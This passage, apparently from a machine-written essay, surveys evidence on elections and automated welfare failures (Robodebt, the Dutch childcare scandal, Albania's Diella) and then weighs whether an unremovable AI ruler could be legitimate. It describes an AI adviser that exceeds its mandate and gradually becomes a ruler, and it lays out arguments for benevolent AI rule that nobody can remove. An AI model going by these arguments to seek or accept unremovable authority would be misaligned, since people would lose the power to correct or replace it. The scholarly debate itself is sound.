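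Acemoglu and colleagues first dealt with this by comparing countries whose incomes had recently followed similar paths, only some of which became democracies. They then estimated how likely each country was to democratise, given its recent income, and adjusted for that. This gave a gain of 20 to 25 per cent. Neither method accounts for unmeasured factors that could both open up politics and improve the economy, such as reformers inside the old regime.

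Their last method used regional waves of democratisation to predict which countries would become democratic. A country is more likely to do so when its neighbours do, whatever the state of its own economy. The estimated gain was about 25 per cent. The method works only if these waves affect a country's income solely by changing its politics. The researchers tried to rule out other routes, including trade and regional slumps. But when communism fell in Eastern Europe, elections and a new economic system arrived together, and no adjustment can fully separate their effects.

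The agreement between the three methods makes a positive effect more likely than not, though all of them use the same data and could share an error. None of them isolates the effect of elections. Acemoglu and colleagues say they measure the joint effect of competitive elections, limits on rulers and wider participation, which usually improve together. They add that becoming a democracy by their definition would move North Korea closer to the average of the electoral democracies in their data, which include Bangladesh and Nepal, but would not turn it into South Korea.

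### Violence by the state

*Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights* (Davenport and Armstrong, 2004) found that between 1976 and 1996, more democracy made no clear difference to repression up to about 8 on a scale from −10 to 10. Beyond that point, repression fell. Elections might make governments less likely to kill or torture their own citizens because victims and their families can vote. *Does Democracy Constrain Rulers or Pacify Dissidents?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015) reports that Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues also found a high threshold.

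A government could therefore hold real elections but have weak courts and a harassed opposition, and treat prisoners no better than an autocracy does. Related research on 144 countries in the same years found that competition for political influence reduced repression the most, but that no single institution could reduce it alone.

Repression can increase for a time as a country moves towards democracy. Davenport's *The Promise of Democratic Pacification*, which covers 137 countries, found that democracies were less repressive, but that repression, especially political restrictions, increased while countries were democratising. Rulers who have just allowed an opposition to organise may still control the police, and have a new reason to use them.

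### Defeating a government by chance

The studies so far compare kinds of regime. In *Electoral Turnovers*, Marx, Pons and Rollet (2024) asked a narrower question: whether a country does better after its voters throw the government out. They collected data on 2,488 national elections between 1946 and 2018 and compared countries where the incumbent narrowly lost with those where the incumbent narrowly won, as in the studies of Brazilian mayors and the US House.

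Over the next four years, countries that had changed government did better on a combined measure of economic performance by 0.27 standard deviations, about enough to move a country from 50th to 40th in a ranking of 100. The clearest gains were lower inflation and more trade, though not everyone would count more trade as better performance, as Marx and colleagues do. Perceived corruption also fell. There was no clear effect on growth in income per head or on human development, which covers health and schooling.

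The result matters for democratic realism because a very close election is nearly the coin toss that Achen and Bartels describe. Voters as a whole have expressed no real preference, yet the country does better on average if the incumbent loses. Marx and colleagues found little sign that the winning challengers were more able politicians. They think the gains arise because new leaders have more to prove and because governments get worse after many years in power. The gains were largely the same in elections held when world oil prices were bad for the incumbent, so a country may benefit from replacing its government even when that government loses through bad luck.

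This means that elections can be useful even when voters choose badly, as long as they sometimes replace the incumbent, though luck still weakens incentives. The finding also seems to hold outside full democracies. About two-fifths of the elections were in other regimes, and the estimated benefits were, if anything, larger where rulers faced fewer checks, though the differences were mostly too small to be sure of.

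### Counting instead of fighting

Przeworski's defence of elections requires even less of voters. He imagines a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin at the end of every term. Rulers would have no reason to govern well, since nothing they did would affect the toss, but he argues that the two sides competing for power might still prefer tossing the coin to fighting.

Suppose the winner of each toss gets 70 of every 100 the state has to share out, the loser gets 30, and both sides look four terms ahead. A civil war would destroy 30 per cent of the total and give each side an even chance of taking the rest, so fighting is worth an average of 35 a term, or 140 over four terms. If only the current term counted, the loser would fight, because 35 is more than 30. But a loser who accepts the result gets 30 now and an average of 50 in each of the next three terms, for a total of 180.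 The winner expects 220 from keeping to the rules, and so has no reason to cancel the next toss and start a war.

With these numbers, the loser will keep accepting defeat as long as she has at least a one-in-six chance of winning each later toss. If the ruler rigs the coin so that rivals have only a one-in-ten chance, they have a reason to take up arms.

Przeworski thinks the two sides could not avoid the coin toss by agreeing on permanent shares, because no agreement can cover every situation, and whoever decided the remaining questions could use that power to weaken the other side. Unlike a coin toss, voting also shows roughly how many people each side could bring to a fight, so the loser learns that rebellion would probably fail and the winner learns how much resistance to expect if she goes too far. Dictators have to get this information from the secret police. Przeworski concedes that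 votes predict the result of a war less well once fighting depends on professional armies and expensive weapons.

The bargain often fails, which weakens this argument more than voters' bad judgement does. In 1999, Przeworski estimated that a democracy would last about 8 years on average in a country with an income per head below $1,000, in 1985 dollars, and 18 years where it was between $1,001 and $2,000. No democracy had ever fallen in a country with an income per head above $6,055, Argentina's level when its democracy fell in 1976. Democracies with a prime minister answerable to parliament lasted 72 years on average, compared with 21 for those with a separately elected president.

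### How often rulers lose and leave

Przeworski (2014), in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, studied about 3,000 elections since 1788. Sixty-eight countries, including China and Russia, had never had a peaceful change of governing party through an election by 2008. On average a country held nine elections before the first such change, but only 3.4 more before the second and 2.3 more before the third.

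Countries rarely reach their first change of government by election because incumbents seldom lose, and many who do lose refuse to go. They have reason to fear leaving, since a defeated general or party chief may face prison, exile or death. After an Islamist party won the first round of Algeria's 1991 election, the army cancelled the second round, and the war that followed killed tens of thousands of people.

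Once the opposition has seen a government leave quietly, it has more reason to do the same when it loses an election itself. In Przeworski's data, no coup or civil war ended elections in a country that had already changed government by election more than six times, setting aside France, which fell to Germany in 1940. He concludes that the habit of leaving office reinforces itself. Wealth may explain some of the pattern, because rich countries are both less likely to suffer coups and more likely to last long enough to change government often.

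Incumbents in working democracies do lose elections. In 2024 the governing party lost seats or vote share in over 80 per cent of the democracies that voted, according to Good Morning America (2024). Parties that had dominated Japan, Botswana and South Africa for decades lost their majorities. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political freedom, counted 18 national elections in "Free" countries in the first half of that year, and the governing party kept power in only half of them. No autocrat lost. Voters in so many countries may have been reacting to a hardship they all shared, as voters in oil states do, so these defeats are better evidence that voters can remove governments than that they judge them well.

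*The Global Incumbency Advantage* (Descamps, Marx and colleagues, 2026) finds that, in national elections since 1945, a party that narrowly won was 13 percentage points more likely to hold power five years later than one that narrowly lost. After seven years the advantage had disappeared. In less democratic countries, it comes mainly from incumbents changing when and how the next election takes place.

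| | Next election on schedule | Next election early | Next election late or never held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least democratic countries | 56% | 26% | 17% |
| Most democratic countries | 74% | 24% | 2% |

Most elected leaders who weaken elections now do so without cancelling them. Bermeo, in *On Democratic Backsliding*, notes that coups and blatant fraud on election day have declined. She adds that gradual changes to a few institutions at a time are harder to resist because nobody can say when democracy ended. Przeworski observes that researchers have classified Russia and Venezuela differently over the past 30 years. In Venezuela, officials declared Nicolás Maduro the winner of the July 2024 election without publishing detailed results. The opposition published copies of tally sheets that showed he had lost heavily, but he was sworn in again in January 2025.

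Statistics are slow to reflect this kind of change. For each year up to 2025, Our World in Data's *Elections recently led to a change in government* (2026) marks a country positively if an election changed its government in that year or the previous 11. If a ruler won fairly and then made sure of never losing, the country could keep its positive mark for more than a decade. Przeworski remains fairly confident, and in the European Center for Populism Studies' interview *Professor Przeworski* he denies that there is a worldwide crisis of democracy.

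### Elections without courts, a free press or parties

Of these outcomes, peaceful removal and the benefits of changing governments depend most directly on elections. Lower repression also depends on much else, and the gains in health and income were measured in countries where courts, newspapers and parties usually improved alongside elections. Independent courts can protect a prisoner whom most voters dislike, and a newspaper can expose a famine years before the next vote. Parties give a defeated politician a reason to wait for the next election, because her colleagues may win it.

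Elections also need these institutions to work. Przeworski quotes the legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Aziz Huq, who argue that real competition needs civil and political rights, neutral officials to run the vote and a predictable legal system. Without any of these, a country with elections would soon have an incumbent who could not lose. Researchers will therefore probably never find a country where they can study competitive elections without the other institutions.

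Every unelected government in these data was run by people, who grow old and die and need soldiers and tax collectors to obey them. Even a dictator's subjects can therefore expect a new ruler eventually, and Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found in 2005 that an autocrat's death can change how fast a country's economy grows. Comparing dictatorships with democracies therefore means comparing two ways of replacing rulers. An AI system that never aged and didn't need soldiers' loyalty would have no equivalent in these data.

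## Automated welfare decisions and how their failures were corrected

No state has given an AI system final authority, but elected governments already use programs to work out who owes them money and whom to suspect of fraud. Two of these programs, in Australia and the Netherlands, contributed to serious harm that took years to correct. Albania's prime minister announced an AI "minister" for public contracts in 2025.

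### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, which came to be called Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to 2010. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the department took income from yearly records and spread it evenly over the year, a method known as income averaging. It treated any gap between that average and the income people had reported as a sign of overpayment.

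Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The program averages her $13,000 over the year, to $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the program will calculate that the department overpaid her by $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in total. She owes nothing, but she has to prove it, perhaps with payslips from years earlier. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about averaging in 2017. He told ANU Reporter that he had found the practice hard to believe at the time.

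The department raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The Australian government elected in 2022 put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in the Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Some mothers later testified that their children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

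The fault was publicly known. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, dates heavy public criticism of the scheme to the end of 2016. Oversight agencies held inquiries, and the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against averaging many times, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts. But each ruling settled only one person's debt. In May 2019 voters re-elected the coalition government that had introduced the scheme.

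A court case ended it six months later. A woman whose debt was based on averaging sued with help from legal aid lawyers, and in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt was unlawful. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone. In 2020 it promised to repay about $720 million, and then agreed to pay another $112 million to settle a class action.

The Labor Party won the May 2022 election after promising a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. The commission began that August and reported in July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal." In a sealed chapter, she recommended that the authorities consider civil and criminal cases against individuals (The New Daily, 2023).

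The 57 recommendations in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) partly address why earlier warnings failed. They include publishing important tribunal decisions and making sure that senior officials hear of them. For automated decisions, the commission wanted a clear route to review, a plain explanation of how the process works, published algorithms that outside experts could examine, and a body to audit the results.

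### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands introduced a childcare allowance in 2005 and had the tax authority pay it. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on new laws, had recommended a hardship clause so that officials could depart from the rules in extreme cases. Ministers refused, in effect because the authority had to apply the rules mechanically and exceptions would disrupt its work. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, recounts this history.

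The authority applied an "all or nothing" rule. Suppose a year's childcare cost €12,000, of which the state paid €10,000, and a mother paid €1,900 of her €2,000 share. The authority could reclaim the entire €10,000 because of the missing €100. If officials also decided that she had acted with malice or gross negligence, she could not get a repayment plan based on her income. She would owe about €417 a month for two years, and if she could not pay, the authority might seize her car or force the sale of her home.

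In 2013 news broke that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to claim Dutch benefits other than childcare benefit. The tax authority then began checking many more childcare benefit applications before paying. A program gave each application a risk score based on earlier correct and incorrect applications, and staff checked the ones it selected. One of the program's several dozen indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Agency concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was discriminatory. The authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used a suspect childcare agency, without first investigating each family.

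A fair risk score would have spread the checks more evenly, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined parents who had made small mistakes. In January 2021, the press estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wrongly accused. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and the authorities took hundreds of children from their homes, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

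Democratic pressure helped cause the harm. The committee blamed the desire of politicians and the wider public to stamp out fraud. From 2013 the prime minister, Mark Rutte, chaired a group of ministers that called for a hard line. The tax authority received €25 million for extra checks and was expected to recover that sum every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. Policy was following public opinion, in Page and Shapiro's sense, at the expense of a small group.

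Officials warned the social affairs minister as early as August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who had not known the rules. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the state, published a report on 232 families, but the responsible minister thought it described an isolated case. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL began to publish details in 2018, and a few members of parliament kept asking questions, though parliament often received late or incomplete answers.

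The Council of State, which is also the country's highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years before abandoning it on 23 October 2019. A junior finance minister resigned that December. In June 2020 the House voted for an inquiry, which reported on 17 December that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

The resignation did the cabinet little harm. An election was already due in March, and NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021) notes that most ministers stayed on as caretakers. Rutte's party came first again, with 34 of the 150 seats, one more than before. The same four parties formed the next government, with Rutte as prime minister. The Socialist Party, whose member Renske Leijten had done much to expose the scandal, fell from 14 seats to 9.

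It took about 70,000 votes to win a seat, so the 26,000 parents and their partners could not have won one even if they had all voted for the same party. Their best hope was that other voters would care on their behalf, and some did. Pieter Omtzigt, who had pursued the affair with Leijten while belonging to one of the governing parties, founded his own party, which won 20 seats in 2023 but lost them all two years later.

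Parliament held a second inquiry into how the scandal could have happened. When it reported in February 2024, many parents were still waiting for proper compensation. In Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024), one couple described their fight to get their children back from foster care.

### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, put an AI system named Diella in charge of buying goods and services for the state. The government had launched Diella that January as a chatbot to help people use the government's website. Albania wants to join the European Union, which has repeatedly complained about corruption in the country's public contracts. Rama promised that Diella would award every contract and make the process "100% free of corruption," according to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders*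 (2025).

Rama has since described a smaller role for Diella. In a speech published by the Albanian Government, he said it would collect and process information, but the official commission for each tender would still make the final decision, and anyone could check the steps by hand. A year after the appointment, the head of the procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that staff had only just drafted its technical specifications. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) quotes her and adds that nobody had named a person who would be legally responsible for Diella's decisions. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, in November 2026 to work alongside Diella. Diella does not seem to have awarded a contract yet.

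The presidential decrees that set up Rama's new government made him responsible for creating and running Diella. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike those provisions down. The court refused on 8 October 2026, with two judges dissenting. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* reports that the court ruled only that it could not hear the case on the grounds the members had raised, and did not decide whether the constitution allows such an appointment.

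The court published its reasons a month later. The judges held that Diella is not a member of the cabinet and has no legal personality, and that using a technical tool cannot transfer a public power. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026), they placed responsibility for anything done through an AI system on the official or body that legally holds the power. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that they also want a clear legal basis for such systems, human oversight, and a way to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

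Anti-corruption prosecutors have accused the director and deputy director of the agency that built and runs Diella of rigging the agency's tenders for a criminal group. Diella's own development was not among those tenders, and nobody had been indicted by August, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). If the accusations are true, Diella would remove bribery from one stage of the process but remain under the control of an agency whose managers took bribes.

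### What the vote did and what other institutions did

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Elections the prime minister's party won while the practice went on | 2016 and 2019 | 2012 and 2017 |
| What ended the practice | A Federal Court case, November 2019 | Council of State rulings, October 2019 |
| Who first agreed to compensate victims | The government that had run the scheme | The government that had run the scheme |
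| Who set up the main inquiry | A new government, after the 2022 election | Parliament, under the same government |
| Next election | The government lost | The prime minister's party won |

Voters did not stop either practice. Australians removed the government two and a half years after Robodebt had ended, and had other reasons to do so, such as the rising cost of living. The vote did lead to the royal commission, because only a government can appoint one and the previous government had not.

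Elections also worked indirectly. An opposition member's motion started the Dutch inquiry, and a member of one of the governing parties chaired it. Competition for votes between parties had given both of them seats and a reason to embarrass ministers or keep their distance from them. A single party that never faced an election might have investigated itself, but its members would have had less to gain from finding anything wrong.

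It is harder to say whether the judges depended on elections. Voters had no part in the rulings of October and November 2019. A government that expects to be in opposition one day has a reason to obey courts, because it will want their protection later. But courts can be independent without local elections. Judges in colonial Hong Kong were respected under an unelected governor, although he answered to an elected government in London.

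Albania is a mixed case. Rama's party has governed since 2013, and voters last chose a parliament four months before he appointed Diella. Prosecutors have still moved against senior officials, including a deputy prime minister whose immunity the ruling majority in parliament was slow to lift (Tirana Times, *Deputy Prime Minister Resuspended By Court Ruling*, 2026). The European Union and the United States had pressed for the reforms that created the prosecutors' office. Hope of joining the Union may therefore be restraining the government more than fear of losing office.

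In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professor Michael Livermore thinks the greatest danger of government by algorithm is the loss of officials who argue, delay and refuse. He finds Albania's plan more defensible than most because matching bids to requirements looks like a technical task, but he warns that it could take away local officials' means of challenging the governing coalition. In both welfare scandals, officials objected and their superiors ignored them for years. Their objections were still useful, because investigators could later read the memos and question the recipients under oath.

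An elected government can withhold the evidence that investigators need. When a Swedish school placement system sent thousands of pupils to the wrong schools, the local government refused to release the code. It argued that the families suing had not proved that they needed the code, which they could not do without seeing it. Social Europe's *When Algorithms Undermine Democracy* (2025) cites this case as an example of secrecy protecting officials, even though Sweden has a very old law on public access to records.

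Robodebt and the Dutch scandal are famous because people eventually exposed them, so the comparison leaves out similar errors that nobody noticed. There is also no matching case from a country without elections, so nobody can tell whether courts or officials there would have acted sooner, later or never. In every case, people had written the rules and could switch the program off at any time. The Australian government switched off Robodebt within weeks of deciding that it would lose in court.

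## Whether weak elections make rule by AI no less legitimate

The Australian government could switch off Robodebt because people still held power over the program. If an AI system had final authority over a state and nobody could remove it, many people would call its rule illegitimate. The evidence about voters suggests a reply to them:

1. Critics say that rule by an AI system would be illegitimate because its subjects could neither understand nor control it.
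2. Citizens of elected states barely understand or control their governments.
3. Elected states are legitimate all the same.
4. So a government can be legitimate even if its subjects do not understand or control it.
5. So a lack of understanding and control cannot be what would make rule by AI illegitimate.

If the argument works, it removes one objection to rule by AI. Such rule might still be illegitimate for another reason, for example if the AI had seized power by force. Philosophers who write about algocracy have supplied several parts of the argument.

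### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) is the best-known statement of the critics' case. He thinks that a legitimate way of making public decisions needs both good results and a fair procedure. If only results mattered, courts could mistreat witnesses whenever this made verdicts more accurate. A fair procedure isn't enough either, because a respectful process could still reliably end in disaster. He argues that a fair procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by leaving less room for both.

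His example is an Amazon warehouse where a program puts each new item on whichever shelf has space. Workers know that the system is efficient, but they cannot find anything unless the program guides them. He fears that public decisions will become similarly hard for people to understand. He argues that knowing a program's general purpose is not enough, because a taxpayer who knows only that a program picks out likely tax evaders cannot dispute the factors that led it to pick her. Governments would find it hard to tell her more, because secrecy laws protect many programs, others derive their own rules from data in ways their makers cannot fully explain, and each new program interacts with many older ones.

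Danaher is concerned less with a machine dictator than with algorithms that collect and organise the information behind public decisions, and so shape what officials and citizens can do. He accepts that an understaffed tax office could use such systems to catch more evasion, and that a carefully designed program might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. But he is pessimistic because he doubts that governments can easily keep these benefits and still let people take part in those decisions and understand them.

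### What ignorant voters have to lose

Chomanski (2022) brings the evidence about voters into the argument in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, where he first uses it against algocracy. Voters have as little reason to study a government's algorithms as to study its budget. When some local governments offered residents mapping software so that they could help with planning, participation did not rise. He compares a government that publishes its code and calls its decisions open to a city that must consult the public before changing a law and invites everyone to a meeting that can be reached only by helicopter. The people subject to welfare algorithms are among those least able to make use of published code.

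He then asks how well people understand decisions made without algorithms. Judges' stated reasons are a poor guide to their real ones. In one study of bail decisions, judges said they weighed many factors, including a defendant's ties to the community, but they mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation.

Chomanski also imagines a queen who tries criminal cases and judges more harshly when she is hungry or her polo team has lost. She takes on a wise adviser who never explains herself, and independent auditors find that the queen's verdicts become more accurate. Later the queen defers to the adviser whenever they disagree, and her accuracy improves again. He argues that if we would welcome the same improvement from an instinct the queen had acquired and could not explain, we should welcome it from the adviser too. He concludes that real voters perhaps "have little to lose from algocratic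 governance," because governments already impose decisions on people who do not know how officials reach them.

He is right that it is unfair to compare a real algorithm with an ideal judge. But a stated reason is useful to a defendant even if it is not the judge's real one. If a judge writes that she refused bail because the defendant has no job, his lawyer can show the appeal court a payslip.

Even if most people don't understand a decision, others may understand it on their behalf. Few Australians knew how the welfare department calculated debts, but a professor of social policy spotted the mistake and tribunal members ruled against the method. Voters can rely on such people, and on opposition politicians who want to embarrass the government, without learning the rules themselves.

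*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), a preprint about superhuman AI in government, distinguishes opacity that better tools or disclosure could cure from reasoning that no human mind could follow. A 2016 case before the Supreme Court of Wisconsin involved the first kind. The court allowed judges to consult a program that scored how likely offenders were to commit new crimes, but not to let it decide the sentence. The program was a simple statistical model that its maker kept as a trade secret, and publishing the formula would have let experts check it. If no human could follow an AI ruler's reasoning, ordinary citizens would have no expert to rely on. That would be a loss even for those who had never relied on one before.

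### Advisers that people can dismiss

Chomanski's cases are about algorithms that advise officials, not a ruler that nobody can remove. The queen can stop deferring to her adviser whenever she likes, and she knows the adviser is accurate because independent auditors have checked. The example therefore requires someone who can tell right verdicts from wrong ones without the adviser's help, and someone who can dismiss the adviser. Without the queen and the auditors, it no longer gives a reason to trust the adviser.

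Algorithms in an elected state can also get legitimacy from the government that uses them, since voters can replace that government with one that stops using them. An AI ruler put in power by a referendum might claim similar legitimacy. But if nobody could remove it, voters who changed their minds could not reverse their decision, and their grandchildren would have no say in it.

An adviser can gradually become a ruler. Rost describes how this might happen to an AI system with a strictly limited job. Legislators see how well it does and give it another task. In a financial crisis it exceeds its mandate, and people approve afterwards because its actions worked. Since problems such as energy, trade and security overlap, there is always a reason to extend its work. Every step might be lawful and popular. After 20 years voters might still be able to remove ministers, but no minister could govern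 without the system. Danaher's and Chomanski's arguments therefore matter to the case of an AI ruler, though neither philosopher was writing about one.

### Whether the usual standards apply to an algorithm

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks that Danaher oversimplifies. He argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of what the public is owed, and that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense. A minister who hides her reasons for closing a hospital wrongs the patients because she owes them an explanation, whereas a program owes nobody anything, so its silence is not a breach of duty. Volkov concludes that standards made for human rulers apply to algorithms with less force, and that philosophers need new grounds for calling rule by algorithm illegitimate. He does not conclude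 that such rule is legitimate.

This only partly supports the argument from weak elections. It weakens the complaint that people could not understand an AI ruler, but it doesn't give the ruler a right to be obeyed. Having no duties to the public doesn't make a ruler legitimate. If a system cannot owe its subjects anything, that seems to be a reason not to give it authority over them.

The people who put the system in charge also still have duties. Albania's constitutional court took this view when it held that the official or body with the legal power is responsible for an AI system's acts. When a human official is responsible, the ordinary standards apply to her. They are hardest to apply when no human holds the power any longer, which is the case critics of AI rule fear most.

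*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often use the word "legitimacy" without drawing on the philosophy behind it. These critics treat two questions as one, whether a system should have power over people at all and whether it uses that power fairly. An AI ruler could make accurate and fair decisions but have no right to make them.

### Weak control and none

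The numbered argument also moves from saying that citizens "barely" control their governments to saying that they do not control them. The findings about voters show that control is weak, uneven and often badly aimed, but they do not show that it is absent. Brazilian mayors stole less when they could run for re-election, and state policies in America have followed public opinion over decades.

Central banks show how much even weak control can constrain an institution. Voters do not choose the head of the central bank, and few could explain an interest-rate decision. Rost points out that the bank still has to meet a published inflation target, release the minutes of its meetings and answer questions from legislators, who have their own economists. Politicians choose its next head and can change its mandate. When one of these checks fails, another can still work. If the minutes are impossible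 to follow, legislators can still question the head of the bank, and if her answers are evasive, the government can appoint someone else when her term ends.

Rost then imagines an AI system far more capable than any person or institution. It has a limited mandate, humans can override it, and people vote regularly on whether to keep it. He argues that these checks would fail together in this case, because each depends on people being able to judge the system's work. If members of parliament cannot follow the system's explanation, they cannot tell whether it is evasive or whether another system would do better. So an AI ruler that people could legally dismiss might be under less control than a central bank.

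Rost draws his tests from democratic theory, so a critic could say that an AI ruler was bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. But this shows only that the tests distinguish between human institutions, and they might still be unfair to a ruler unlike any of them. Rost also expects people to understand more than they need to in order to remove a ruler. Voters can throw out a government without understanding its reasoning, as long as they can see that they are hungry or that the hospitals have closed. If an AI ruler's failures were that obvious and voters had real power to dismiss it, they could use that power even if they were ignorant. They would be much less likely to notice a failure that took years to show.

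Officials and judges, as well as voters, help control an elected government, because they can resist hasty or tyrannical decisions. This is why Livermore, in The Regulatory Review, does not want algorithms to replace them. An AI ruler that also did the work of the civil service would face no such resistance.

### If elected governments are illegitimate too

Some philosophers deny that elected states are legitimate. A. John Simmons, for example, argues that existing states lack a moral right to rule because hardly anyone has really consented to them. If he is right, the weakness of elections doesn't make an AI ruler any more legitimate, because it would lack that right too. People would still have good reason to prefer an illegitimate government they could replace peacefully to one they could not.

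A less drastic view is that legitimacy comes in degrees. Chomanski softens Danaher's premise in this way, suggesting that a lack of understanding and participation is a reason to think a government's legitimacy is reduced, not proof that it has none. If control works the same way, an elected government that voters barely control is less legitimate than most people suppose, and an AI ruler that nobody controls is less legitimate still. The evidence about voters then narrows the gap in legitimacy between the two. It could close the gap only if elections had no effect on governments, and even then only for people who value elections solely for the control they give.

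Voters' weak control over governments can also be a reason to strengthen that control. When Brazil published audits of its mayors, some voters used them. A country that found its elections working badly could try more measures like this before it considered abolishing elections.

### What a vote gives people besides better policy

Philosophers have defended voting on grounds that do not require voters to choose well. David Estlund argues that knowing best does not give someone the right to rule. A doctor may know that her neighbour should stop smoking, but she has no right to take away his cigarettes. On this view, even a perfectly accurate AI system would need some further justification for ruling.

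Niko Kolodny thinks what matters is that nobody is another person's inferior. If one citizen's opinion decides what happens and another's never can, the second is the first's inferior, however kindly she is treated. An equal vote prevents this. Thomas Christiano adds that people must be able to see that the state treats them as equals, and anyone can see that each person has one vote.

The defence of elections as a way to treat citizens as equals survives most of the evidence about voters. People who vote in anger at a drought have the same vote as people who have read the budget, so blaming governments for events they didn't control makes nobody inferior. One vote hardly ever decides an election, but that is true of everyone's vote, so this doesn't make anyone inferior either. Evidence that policy follows the preferences of the affluent is a bigger threat, because it suggests that equal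 votes don't bring equal influence. But that evidence is disputed, and it is a reason to limit the influence of money rather than to abolish elections.

It is less clear that equal standing rules out an AI ruler. Kolodny is concerned with relations between people. If an AI system were not a person and nobody controlled it, its subjects would all be equally powerless and might be no one's inferiors, just as nobody is inferior to the weather. A defender of AI rule could say that it would treat people more equally than parliaments do. But somebody would have designed the system and chosen its goals. Danaher argues that rule by the programmers is no better, since they would be an expert elite ruling everyone else. Over time the programmers might lose control too, which would weaken the objection from equality but strengthen the objection from lack of control.

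Philip Pettit's defence of democracy fits the AI case better. He defines freedom as not being under anyone's uncontrolled power. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time. A state avoids dominating its citizens only if they have an equal share in controlling it. As Rost notes, even a perfectly benevolent AI ruler would fail this test, because its subjects would depend on its goodwill.

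But Pettit asks for real control, so the evidence about voters weakens his defence more than Kolodny's. If droughts and recessions decided every election, citizens would have equal control only because none of them had any. The studies of opinion and policy suggest that citizens together do have some influence over many years, though perhaps not equally. Pettit also counts challenges in court and in the press as part of control. In both welfare scandals, these challenges did more than the vote to end the practice.

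Achen and Bartels have a low opinion of voters' judgement but still defend elections. At the end of *Democracy for Realists*, they list benefits of elections that don't depend on voters choosing good policies. The table shows each benefit, the evidence on it, and how it would apply under an AI ruler that nobody could remove.

| Benefit of elections | What the evidence suggests | Under an unremovable AI ruler |
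|---|---|---|
| People accept who is in charge | Mostly true in rich countries that have changed government before, often untrue elsewhere | Nobody could reopen the question, whether or not they accepted the answer |
| No party stays in power for ever | True where elections are honest, even if luck decides who loses | Lost |
| Rulers have a reason to tolerate opposition | True while each side expects another chance to win | Would depend on the system's goals |
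| Taking part in politics develops people's character | Hard to test, and many citizens take little part | Mostly lost, except in local or advisory bodies |
| Politicians avoid being caught breaking widely shared moral rules | Supported by the studies of Brazilian mayors | Would depend on the system's goals |

To illustrate the last benefit, they say that no president would strangle a kitten on the White House lawn in front of television cameras. That is a very low standard, but many unelected rulers have done far worse in public. The second benefit is the hardest for an unremovable ruler to replace. Good goals could make an AI system tolerant and honest, but they could not give its subjects a different ruler.

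### A benevolent and capable AI

The best case for an unremovable AI ruler is that the threat of removal might not make it govern any better. Voters need that threat with politicians, who have careers, friends and donors to look after. But in the earlier effort model, a ruler who cared enough about good results worked hard without any election. Suppose an AI system cared only about its subjects' welfare and was far better than any government at working out how to improve it. It would strengthen the levees before the flood, and would have no reason to stimulate the economy just before a vote or choose a popular policy it knew was wrong.

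Such a system would answer part of Robert Dahl's objection that no group had ever shown the knowledge and virtue needed to be the guardians of everyone else. Rost notes that a superhuman AI might have the knowledge. Its subjects would still have to trust that it was virtuous.

Their trust would have to be right when they handed over power, because they could not correct a mistake later. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of all politicians govern well. At each election, voters dismiss 60 per cent of bad governments and 40 per cent of good ones, only a little better than tossing a coin, and a politician chosen at random takes over. Suppose also that an AI system has a 90 per cent chance of being a good ruler, and that a bad one stays bad.

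| Arrangement | Share of time under a good ruler, in the long run | Chance of a bad ruler for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians, with coin-toss elections | 50% | None |
| Politicians, with slightly better elections | 60% | None |
| AI system that nobody can remove | 90% on average | 10% |
| AI system that voters can replace with another, equally likely to be good | 93% | None |

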